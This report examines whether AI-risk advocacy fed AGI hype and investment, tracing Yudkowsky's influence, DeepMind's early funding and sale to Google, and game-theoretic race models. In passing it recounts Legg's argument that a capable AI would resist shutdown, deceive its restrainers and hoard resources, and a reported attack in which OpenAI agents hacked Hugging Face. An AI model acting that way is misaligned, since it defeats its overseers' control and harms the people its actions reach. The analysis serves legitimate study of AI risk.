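# AI risk advocacy as a source of hype and investment in advanced AI

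## The claim and the people it concerns

AI risk advocacy is writing, organising and funding meant to persuade people that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. It grew out of a small movement that formed around 2000. Several founders and investors of today's leading AI companies read the movement's arguments or knew the people who made them. Critics and some advocates therefore suspect that this advocacy helped start the race its supporters warned against.

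The bluntest version of this idea came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do what people do with their minds, and Yudkowsky is a writer who had by then spent more than two decades warning about such machines. Smoking Robot's newsletter piece *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reprints Altman's reasons. He wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision to start openai". He also wrote that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind, the London start-up that Google later bought, to get funded when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of opinions people can voice without seeming outlandish). Later sections check each of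 these claims against the record.

The post is peculiar evidence. In December 2022, two months before it, Yudkowsky had told Altman on Twitter that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. So any influence he had on Altman must have come through his writing or through people who had read it. The praise was also barbed, since Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build AGI and Altman was thanking him for speeding it up. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, adds that Altman has suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Altman may have been sincere, needling an opponent, or quite possibly both. In the post, he marked his main judgement as opinion and offered no dates or documents for the rest.

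People in this dispute use "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely. In this report, AGI means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The Times profile defines it more strictly, as a system that can do everything the human brain can do, so a founder who says that AGI is close may be right on one definition and wrong on the other. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, and this is what Yudkowsky expects to kill everyone. He connects the two through what he calls an intelligence explosion, a sudden jump in AI capabilities that could take a system from the human level to far beyond it.

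Hype means expectations about a technology that exceed the evidence and help attract money, talent or policy support. Whether a statement is hype depends on the evidence available when it is made, so a forecast can be hype even if it later comes true. In 2010 nothing like today's systems existed, and a confident promise of AGI within a few decades went well beyond the evidence. The same promise made in 2026 has far more evidence to support it.

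### The advocates

Before Yudkowsky became an opponent of AI, he wanted to build an AGI himself, according to the Times profile. He left school after eighth grade because of chronic illness, taught himself computer science and spent his time online with the Extropians, a group of futurists. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met the teenage Yudkowsky, recalled that he thought AGI was coming soon and seemed to think nobody else was smart enough to create it.

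According to TIME (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Futurists use "singularity" to mean the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. In 2005 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on "friendly AI", meaning AI that shares human values and cares about human well-being. The longer he worked on it, the harder he thought it was, partly because he saw intelligence and benevolence as separate traits, so a machine would not become kinder as it became smarter. He also thought a powerful system pursuing almost any goal might adopt strategies that harm people.

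This history matters for Altman's claim because Yudkowsky wanted to build an AGI before he wanted to stop one, and even when he first argued for caution, he assumed that someone could build one. A reader who came away from those early writings wanting to build a (friendly) AGI had not necessarily misread them.

Most scientists paid no attention. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the two best-known writers on the singularity, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". The scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes his remark with some sympathy and dates the start of formal work on the subject to the 2000s. Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute was looking for an audience outside the universities, and from 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a conference where futurists and AI researchers shared a stage with technology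 investors. Yudkowsky founded the community blog LessWrong in 2009, and in 2010 he began a Harry Potter fan fiction, eventually more than 600,000 words long, to teach his style of reasoning. The Times profile's author says he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, "somewhat sheepishly", that the book inspired their choice of career.

The other central figure is Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the arguments to technology executives. Some people in the movement regard the book as an academic version of Yudkowsky's ideas, but the two men influenced each other. In December 1998, Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians' mailing list that a superintelligent machine should choose its own morality, and Bostrom objected. "Yudkowsky" in Altman's post is thus partly shorthand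 for a circle of people who had been arguing with one another for years.

Two other groups gave the circle money and reach. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many early members focused mainly on global poverty, and a large part of the movement later turned to AI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls Yudkowsky a key thinker motivating effective altruism and its founders. That is probably too strong for the founders and about right for the later turn to AI. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others started in 2014, is best known for open letters, including the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

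Early AI risk advocates were connected to the technology business. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* names the venture capitalist Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the movement before 2013, when it had close ties to transhumanism (the project of using technology to overcome human biological limits). It also lists OpenAI among the new AI safety organisations of the following decade, alongside the Future of Life Institute and two research centres at Cambridge. Many people saw OpenAI as a safety organisation when it began.

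Yudkowsky himself now opposes such companies. In April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because he no longer expected humanity to survive. From February 2023 he told podcast audiences that people should not build advanced AI. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban.

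### Three versions of the claim

People who say that the doomsayers fed the boom may mean any of three things. It helps to give each a name.

The belief claim, which is the broadest, is that people who encountered the warnings became convinced that AGI is near and will determine the future. Altman's first reason, that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested, falls under this claim. People who acquire this belief may become campaigners, engineers or investors, or may do nothing about it.

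The founding claim is narrower and easier to check. It is that the belief led particular people to found a laboratory, fund one, or speed up an existing one because they feared that someone worse would develop advanced AI first. (When every developer takes more risk for fear of being overtaken, the situation is called a race dynamic.) Altman's statements about DeepMind and OpenAI are founding claims, and each concerns a few people and a specific date.

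The promotion claim is that when executives of today's AI companies say their product might end the world, they are also advertising how powerful it is, above all to investors. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) describes the people who warn of extinction as "some of the biggest champions of the industry". That description fits Altman but not Yudkowsky, who wants the industry closed, and treating the two men as one party causes a good deal of confusion. The promotion claim could be true even if no founder had ever read LessWrong, and Yudkowsky's writings could have been decisive in 2010 and 2015 even if today's warnings earn the companies nothing.

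Events in 2026 have made the promotion claim harder to judge. The September Hindustan Times report *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes OpenAI and Anthropic preparing for stock-market listings that could value them in the trillions of dollars, while some of their own staff say the technology may escape control. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic scientist, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. Such warnings could serve as publicity before a share sale, but Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned over the same fear, which is hard to explain as promotion. By then, actual incidents also supported the warnings, including a July attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's software agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so an executive might profit from describing such an attack without exaggerating it.

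Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a related but separate argument that much technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, however good the intentions. On this view, the research itself speeds progress, because a more obedient system is also more useful. Whether the argument is right does not depend on whether warnings about AI risk have influenced investors.

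### What each version has to show

Each version is a causal claim with four links. People have to encounter the message (exposure), accept the relevant part of it (belief), and act on it (decision). The outcome also has to differ from what would have happened anyway (difference).

| Link | Belief claim | Founding claim | Promotion claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Future staff, investors and officials met the warnings | A named founder or funder met them before acting | Investors, customers or officials hear a company's warnings |
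| Belief | They came to think AGI near and decisive | That person came to think so | They rate the company's systems as more powerful |
| Decision | None needed | The person founded, funded or sped up a laboratory for that reason | They invest, buy or make policy in the company's favour |
| Difference | The belief would otherwise have spread later or less widely | The laboratory would otherwise have come later, stayed smaller or not existed | The company would otherwise have raised or sold less |

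The belief claim is the easiest to support because it asserts the least, but it also explains the least. Beliefs affect investment only when people act on them, so anyone arguing that the warnings led to investment also needs the founding claim or the promotion claim.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. Documents from the time, such as emails, pitch materials and diaries, can show what someone had read and what reason they gave before they knew how things would turn out. Later testimony is a less reliable source for the same facts. Financial records show who paid whom and when, so they establish what people decided but very little about why. Thiel, for example, funded the Singularity Institute and then became DeepMind's first major investor after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders in 2010. He could have encountered the arguments through these connections, but the investment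 doesn't show whether he was persuaded by them or simply liked the founders.

Researchers can compare market data, such as share prices and funding rounds, with the dates of warnings and product launches. This helps assess both the promotion claim and the rival explanation that working systems attracted the money. Experiments can isolate the effect of warnings on belief, because researchers can show a warning to one randomly chosen group and something else to another. Their weakness is that a survey panel in the 2020s poorly represents a handful of rich technologists in 2010.

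Much of the case for the founding claim rests on what founders have said afterwards, and two statements by Altman show why that case is weaker than it looks. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort (Fortune, 2025). He was recalling events from a decade earlier, as head of a company then worth about $157 billion, and a story in which everybody else was too timid makes him look good. Also in 2014, Google bought DeepMind, whose founders were trying to build AGI. Altman could still be right, since Google may have wanted DeepMind's engineers and cared little about AGI, but his recollection alone cannot settle the question.

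The other statement is an email that Altman wrote to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. In it he favoured a course that he expected to discourage rivals from releasing models of comparable strength and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his weblog in July 2026. Altman was giving a plainly competitive motive to people who would act on it, before anyone knew how large the market would become. Four months later, he publicly credited Yudkowsky. The email shows how different Altman's reasons can sound when he is writing to a board, but it isn't evidence of why he helped start OpenAI almost seven years earlier.

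The emails from OpenAI's founding are imperfect evidence of what the founders believed. A founder writing to a donor known to fear AI will emphasize the danger, whatever he privately thinks, and the emails that surface in a lawsuit are those one side wanted a court to read. Still, they record what people said at the time, and nobody could revise them after the company succeeded.

Neither kind of document establishes the fourth link. When Altman calls Yudkowsky "critical" to the decision to start OpenAI, he is saying that the decision would not have been made without Yudkowsky, and he is guessing, as anyone else would be. The usual reply is that somebody else would have built the same thing. Testing that reply requires looking at what other laboratories were already doing and whether the money arrived before or after a capability demonstration, meaning a result that showed what a system could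 do, rather than an argument about what a future system might do.

The warnings may also have had little effect on speed. Some people inside the movement think that without them, a large technology company or finance firm with no interest in safety would have built AGI, and that the warnings mostly changed who is in front. Others answer that the warnings added competitors to a field that had few, which would make the race both faster and harder to stop. Altman used the word "accelerate" but did not say by how many years.

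## How a warning can persuade someone to build

Altman thanked Yudkowsky for speeding up the development of advanced AI, which Yudkowsky wanted to stop. Anyone who warns that a machine could end humanity is also telling the listener that such a machine is possible, would be immensely powerful and may arrive soon. Many who give such warnings add that somebody will build it unless governments step in. A listener can accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion that nobody should build it.

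| Premise | Campaigner for a ban | Founder who fears AGI | Founder who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI would be immensely powerful | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| It may come within a working lifetime | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| It could end humanity | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Someone will build it whatever we do | Rejects, or thinks a ban worth trying | Accepts | May accept |
| Nobody knows how to build it safely | Accepts | Makes an exception for their own team | Sees no great problem |

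A warning about AGI can attract a founder who dismisses the danger, because it describes a powerful technology. A founder who fears AGI builds it partly out of that fear, and has to believe that the technology is coming anyway and that their own laboratory would handle it better than the others. Altman reasoned this way in May 2015, when he wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that AI almost certainly could not be stopped and that someone other than Google should get there first.

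### Attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes how true information can do harm. In an idea hazard, spreading a general idea creates a risk even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. In an attention hazard, drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even if the idea is already published. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and public worry about one of them narrows the search. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, for instance, an attacker may conclude that viruses are an especially promising weapon.

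The term "attention hazard" better describes early AI risk advocacy. The mathematician I. J. Good had published his speculations about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, so the idea was already public by the 2000s, but advocates could still persuade clever or wealthy people to take it seriously.

Bostrom's attacker means harm, but a founder may mean well. *Information Hazards* also discusses a closer precedent, the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first. Bostrom calls this fear reasonable given what they knew, though it turned out to be unfounded. Richard Feynman, one of those scientists, later thought that he had been right to join but wrong not to reconsider once Germany could clearly be beaten without the bomb. The scientists feared a single enemy, and its defeat removed their reason for building the bomb, whereas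 a founder who fears careless rivals in general has no such point at which to stop building.

Bostrom accepted that the problem might apply to his own field. He wrote that efforts to think about existential risk could do more harm than good, although he liked to believe that on balance they reduce the risk. He gave no evidence for that belief. He also didn't think silence was an easy remedy, since clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can convince people that it is valuable.

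### The founder's calculation

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can decide to build AI because they think a rival would be more likely to cause one. Suppose a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if a rival builds AGI first and 10% if the founder does, and expects a 30% chance of being first after entering the field. If the founder stays out, the risk is 20%. Entering lowers it to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, if nothing else changes. On these numbers, a founder who cares only about preventing catastrophe should start a laboratory.

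But a new competitor may make everyone hurry. Suppose the extra pressure adds 5 percentage points to the risk no matter who wins, raising it to 15% if the founder wins and 25% if a rival does. The total risk is then 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 25% = 22%, which is worse than if the founder had stayed out. Entering reduces the total risk only if the extra pressure adds less than 3 points, which is the founder's 30% chance of winning multiplied by the 10-point safety advantage.

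The margin is thin and depends entirely on the founder's own estimates. If the founder's laboratory would actually carry a 15% risk, the break-even increase falls to 1.5 points. If it also has only a 10% chance of being first, the break-even increase falls to half a point. Founders often overrate their own competence and chances. The added pressure is also the easiest factor to ignore, because it raises the risk at other laboratories. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this effect central to its case, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and so is generally not in the racer's own interest.

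The problem gets worse when many people make this calculation separately. If nineteen out of twenty potential founders decide to stay out, the one with the most optimistic estimates still starts a laboratory. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it leaves "the least cautious actor determining the outcome". Government officials may make a similar calculation about a rival country.

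So far the sum has counted only the probability of catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also counts how bad the catastrophe would be. In Tan's model two players race to deploy AGI, and the winner takes everything. For a player who expects to be safer than the rival, the advantage of going first is

π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival)

where V is the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the cost of a catastrophe, and each π the probability that a player's system is safe. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. With the founder's numbers, π_self is 0.9 and π_rival is 0.8, so the premium is a tenth of D. Anyone who persuades this founder that the catastrophe would be ten times worse has made the premium ten times larger.

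If both players are equally safe, the last term disappears and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on who wants to go first. In Tan's model, a more frightening warning either has no effect or makes a confident player keener to deploy. This is partly because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will continue by default, so a player who waits comes second. Tan contrasts this with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon on whether to race at all, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. A founder choosing in 2010 or 2015 was arguably closer to the situation in that earlier work, and had more reason to ask whether there needed to be a race.

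### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who were part of the advocates' own circle, analyzed the dangers of racing in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI existed. In their model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

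In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

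To derive the rule for two teams that know each other's capabilities, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s.

1. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth about s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI works.
2. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e).
3. Overtaking therefore does not pay as long as s − Δ is no greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
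4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

This matches the rule in the paper. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. At half the enmity, it chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40%. A follower that overtook the leader would then have a safety level of 0.3 and a payoff of 0.3. Conceding is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by reducing safety to overtake.

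Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capability ranges from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the paper's formula for full information gives an average disaster risk of 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers their average risk from 67% to 42%. The formula is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts, but they suggest that hostility can matter more than one extra competitor.

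Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In that case, the risk with two teams at full enmity is only 50%. The later paper *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* qualifies this conclusion, finding that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

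In this model, a warning can increase the number of teams by inspiring somebody to start another one. It can also raise or lower enmity. A listener who concludes that AGI would be a disaster in Google's hands has an enmity towards Google close to 1. Other listeners may conclude that all the teams share one danger and should cooperate, which lowers enmity. Armstrong and colleagues hoped for this. They wrote that "friendly teams make friendly AIs" and recommended that teams build trust, share technology or merge.

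The model leaves out the main benefit that advocates expected from warnings. Its teams already know exactly how dangerous their choices are, so a warning cannot make them more careful by revealing a danger they had overlooked. The number of teams is also fixed in advance, and no team can stay out, pause or be safer than its rivals for the same loss of speed. The model therefore cannot represent the founder's belief that their own project carries a 10% risk and a rival's carries 20%. It helps explain the pressure that an entrant adds, but is much less useful for judging whether a particular entrant was right to enter.

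A warning can have a different effect when competitors have time to react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms face a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. In a middle range, they may either race or hold back. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. A warning that convinces firms the danger is high could therefore slow them down, roughly the opposite of Tan's result. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

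A warning's effect depends on what kind of danger people believe in. In the basic model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), uniformly higher risk always shortens the race. In a variant where firms remain exposed to the danger even after they stop, a severe but constant risk cannot end the race, because the firms have little left to lose. In that case, telling a developer that doom is already nearly certain may restrain it less than showing that each further step adds to the danger.

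There is little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who trailed tended to make less safe choices. But the race was short, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and the finding came from exploratory analysis, so we can infer little from it about how a founder would treat a danger to everybody.

### Promises too distant to check

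All of this reasoning works only if the listener sincerely believes the warning. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains investment in a way that hardly depends on sincerity. Ordinary hype soon fades, because the product disappoints people or never arrives. "Deep hype" overpromises a transformation of civilisation so distant and vague that almost nobody can check it now, so investors never reach the point of disappointment and keep putting money in.

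Belsunces Gonçalves sorts statements from AGI's promoters into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. The scheme covers warnings of extinction as well as promises of abundance, since both present AGI as urgent and unavoidable. The warnings also let developers pose as humanity's guardians, and they draw attention away from present harms. This is close to what other critics call criti-hype, criticism that spreads a technology's inflated claims by turning them into fears.

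The paper describes a recognisable style of promotion but gives only weak evidence that this style attracted investment. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical and builds it from selected statements, mostly by industry leaders. It has no comparison case, such as AI companies that raised money without talking about AGI. It names nuclear fusion and quantum computing as technologies that also stay just out of reach, but does not explain why AGI attracted so much more capital. It also gets the order of events wrong in a passage about how alarm spread, placing the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May.

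Investors can also check some of these promises, though forecasters often move their dates when they miss them. The paper quotes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who in 2011 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028; Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who said it could come as early as 2026; and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who said 2030.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, similarly describes claims about AGI's transformative effects as central to the companies' pitch to investors. Fortune reported in March 2025 that many researchers regarded industry leaders' predictions as marketing spin, and that such predictions helped justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. Both sources are evidence of what investors heard, but they don't establish why they invested.

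Belsunces Gonçalves concedes that the grander promises became more believable because of ChatGPT's success and OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, which suggested that larger models perform better. Both OpenAI funding deals that Belsunces Gonçalves describes, Microsoft's $10 billion partnership of January 2023 and the $40 billion round of April 2025, came after ChatGPT. Deep hype would therefore better explain the money that arrived in the early 2010s, when investors in AGI had little except promises to rely on.

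## DeepMind's first investors and its sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for between $600 million and $650 million, before it had released a product. Until then, a handful of investors funded the company, and some of them also funded AI risk advocacy. Two biographies cover this history: Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), about Altman, and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), about Hassabis, which draws on more than thirty hours of interviews with him.

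### Two founders and a warning

Hassabis came to AGI through games. He was a chess master at thirteen and a lead video game programmer by seventeen. In 1998 he co-founded a studio, Elixir, and promised a game that would simulate a country of about a million individual citizens. The game released five years later had one city and received mediocre reviews. After Elixir closed in 2005, he took a doctorate in neuroscience. According to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a long summary of Mallaby's book, he finished the doctorate in 2009 convinced that AGI was achievable and urgent. Nothing in this history involves Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

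Legg was much closer to that crowd. His 2008 dissertation, *Machine Super Intelligence*, built on a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would do as well as possible in any environment, given unlimited computing power. Nobody could build such an agent, but Legg considered how it would behave and concluded that a sufficiently capable machine would resist being switched off, deceive people who tried to restrain it and gather far more resources than it needed. It would do so in pursuit of almost any goal, because these actions would help it reach that goal.

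Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at University College London, where Legg had a research fellowship. That year Legg gave a lecture that Mallaby says led to DeepMind's founding. Mallaby described the surviving video to Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. In the video, Legg says that computers and algorithms are improving and that superintelligence should arrive around 2030, then adds with a smile that it may do things people cannot control. An audience member objects that he has offered no remedy, and Legg giggles and repeats the question of how to stop it.

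Hassabis already had his ambition, so "caused" is too strong if it means that the lecture gave it to him. At the lecture he saw that a colleague took AGI as seriously as he did, when very few scientists would. Legg's talk was also a warning, but that doesn't seem to have put either of them off. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, when he was helping to run DeepMind, Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century". He was both a founder and one of the people giving the warnings, although people often picture entrepreneurs as a separate group who draw the wrong lesson from what advocates say.

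### The 2010 Singularity Summit

Hassabis and Legg needed money, and most investors turned them down. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), written by an angel investor, quotes Hassabis saying "finding initial funding for this was very hard". The author finds the refusals reasonable because DeepMind had no product or revenue.

In August 2010, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis talked about different approaches to building AGI. Millicosm's *Book Review*, retelling Mallaby's account, reports that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, who was also funding the Singularity Institute. Hagey also writes that Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel.

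Hassabis expected to get about a minute with Thiel at a gathering in Thiel's house, where many other people would be pitching ideas. He read everything he could about Thiel beforehand and learned that he had played chess as a junior. According to tianpan.co, Hassabis skipped the business plan and told Thiel that chess is such a good game because of the tension between the bishop and the knight, which players treat as roughly equal although each can do things the other cannot. Thiel was intrigued and agreed to a proper meeting. Within months he had invested £1.4 million.

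This summary leaves Yudkowsky out and puts the whole Summit in Thiel's mansion, so it is not a reliable guide to who was where. But Hassabis had already picked out Thiel and would probably have found a way to speak to him that evening without Yudkowsky's introduction. It is harder to see how Hassabis, an unknown Londoner, would have been in the same room as Thiel without the Summit.

The biographies differ more over what happened inside Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Hagey concentrates on Thiel, while Mallaby gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner and former PayPal colleague. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) reports Mallaby's view that Nosek championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end, and that Thiel encouraged his partners to make such contrarian bets. Nosek then joined DeepMind's board. If Mallaby is right, Nosek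 pushed harder for the investment than Thiel, the movement's best-known funder, and Thiel's exposure to Yudkowsky's arguments explains less of the decision.

Thiel also had reservations about DeepMind being based in London. Hassabis later said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought a big technology company could succeed only in Silicon Valley. The founders had to persuade him to let them stay.

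### Who else paid

The investment fund of Jaan Tallinn, the movement's other early funder, took part in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds, but not the first, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn is often listed with Thiel as one of DeepMind's original backers, an error he has publicly corrected. *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2020), an event page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes him as a former investor director of DeepMind. That role may partly explain why people remember his investment as larger and earlier than it was.

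Elon Musk had a bigger holding. At the time of the sale his trust held 505,051 of about 16.4 million shares, or 3%, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, which took the figures from a filing with the British company register. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested to keep an eye on artificial intelligence, which he thought might be dangerous, and not for the return. He said this after the sale had already earned him a return. Still, a 3% holding suits someone who wants to follow a company without running it, and his attempt to stop Google from buying DeepMind fits the reason he gave.

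Founders Fund held 27% of DeepMind's shares. By the figures in Pulse's article, the three founders together held 31%, although the article opens by claiming that they held less than Founders Fund. The founders always had a majority on the board.

| Investor | Money or stake | Tie to the risk movement |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | £1.4 million at the start, $9.2 million in the third round; 27% at the sale | Thiel funded the Singularity Institute |
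| Horizons Ventures | $13.6 million in the third round | None reported |
| Elon Musk | 3% at the sale | Said he invested to watch a dangerous technology |
| Jaan Tallinn | Second and third rounds; about 1% | One of its main donors |

The third round nearly failed. DeepMind was trying to raise $65 million when Nosek called to say that his partners at Founders Fund no longer wanted to lead the round. They saw no product and no plan for revenue, and a venture fund normally has to return its investors' money within about ten years. Suleyman turned to Solina Chau, who ran Horizons Ventures for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. She had met Hassabis in 2012 and liked the science. She became the largest investor in the round, which closed at just over $25 million. Her investment and the $9.2 million from Founders Fund left a little over $2 million for everyone else, so Tallinn's share was small.

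By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing further in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and AI too mainstream. Few people outside the field were paying attention to AI then, but that autumn a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto had beaten every earlier method at recognising images, and the large technology companies had begun to compete for people who understood the technology.

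Thiel's reasons sound like those of an investor who likes unpopular bets and sees this one becoming popular. Someone who believed that AGI would decide humanity's future would hardly lose interest because other people had noticed it. Thiel could have believed Yudkowsky's arguments and still thought the price wrong, and his fund did put in more money. But in the chain from exposure to belief to decision, there is good evidence that he was exposed to the arguments but little good evidence that he believed them.

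### Atari

By the end of 2013, DeepMind had a program that taught itself to play old video games. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, but not the rules. A neural network learned to recognise what mattered in the picture, and the program used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to find moves that raised the score.

Earlier attempts to combine the two had tended to fail. One frame of a game looks almost exactly like the next, and a network that trains on a long run of similar examples overwrites what it learned before. DeepMind had its program store each situation, the move it made, the reward and what followed, then train on random samples that mixed recent moments with much older ones.

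DeepMind tested the same program, with the same settings, on seven Atari games. It beat previous methods on six and an expert human player on three. The program was far narrower than AGI, but it demonstrated the kind of capability the founders had been promising, since one general method had learned several different tasks.

The risk movement's only contribution to this result was some of the money that paid for it. Volodymyr Mnih, the main researcher, had studied reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta and neural networks under Hinton in Toronto. The underlying learning rule dated from 1989. DeepMind contributed by hiring researchers from both fields, about fifty in all by 2013, and giving them time to work without asking for a product.

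### The sale

Google seems to have become interested partly through Musk. According to millicosm, he bragged about his small stake in DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's chief executive. At a birthday party for Musk in 2013, Page took Hassabis for a walk and argued that building the necessary computing infrastructure would take Hassabis most of his career. "Why don't you take advantage of what I've already created?" he asked. The Atari paper came out that December, after talks had begun, so its publication can't have started them, although Google may well have seen the results earlier.

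Facebook was also bidding for DeepMind. Over dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis steered the conversation from AI to virtual reality and 3D printing to see how he would react. Zuckerberg was equally enthusiastic about all of them, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not understand why AI would be bigger than the rest. Hassabis says that Facebook offered more money. Its offer had a lower share price than Google's and made up the difference with large bonuses for the founders.

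Musk tried to stop the sale to Google. He told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI, and he worked with Nosek on a rival bid, but Google could credibly promise the computing power that Hassabis wanted. (Musk's own quarrel with Page over the subject belongs to the story of OpenAI.)

Google and DeepMind reached the price through ordinary bargaining over scarce staff. Google's negotiator proposed to pay about $10 million for each of DeepMind's thirty to forty core researchers, or $300 million to $400 million. Suleyman and Hassabis replied that this was not quite half of what the company was worth, and used Facebook's interest to push the figure up. Google was valuing the researchers, and its main reason to pay more was that a competitor wanted them, though Page might have paid less for the same people if he had not believed in AGI. At a price of $600 million, Founders Fund's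 shares were worth about $164 million. After the sale, an investor could want to back an AGI start-up without any view on whether AGI would be dangerous.

Concern about risk showed up most clearly in the conditions. The founders asked for three things and, as tianpan.co reports, got all of them:

- an independent ethics and safety board of scientists, philosophers and other experts, with authority over how Google used DeepMind's technology anywhere in the company
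- a ban on military uses
- control over their own research, with DeepMind staying in London

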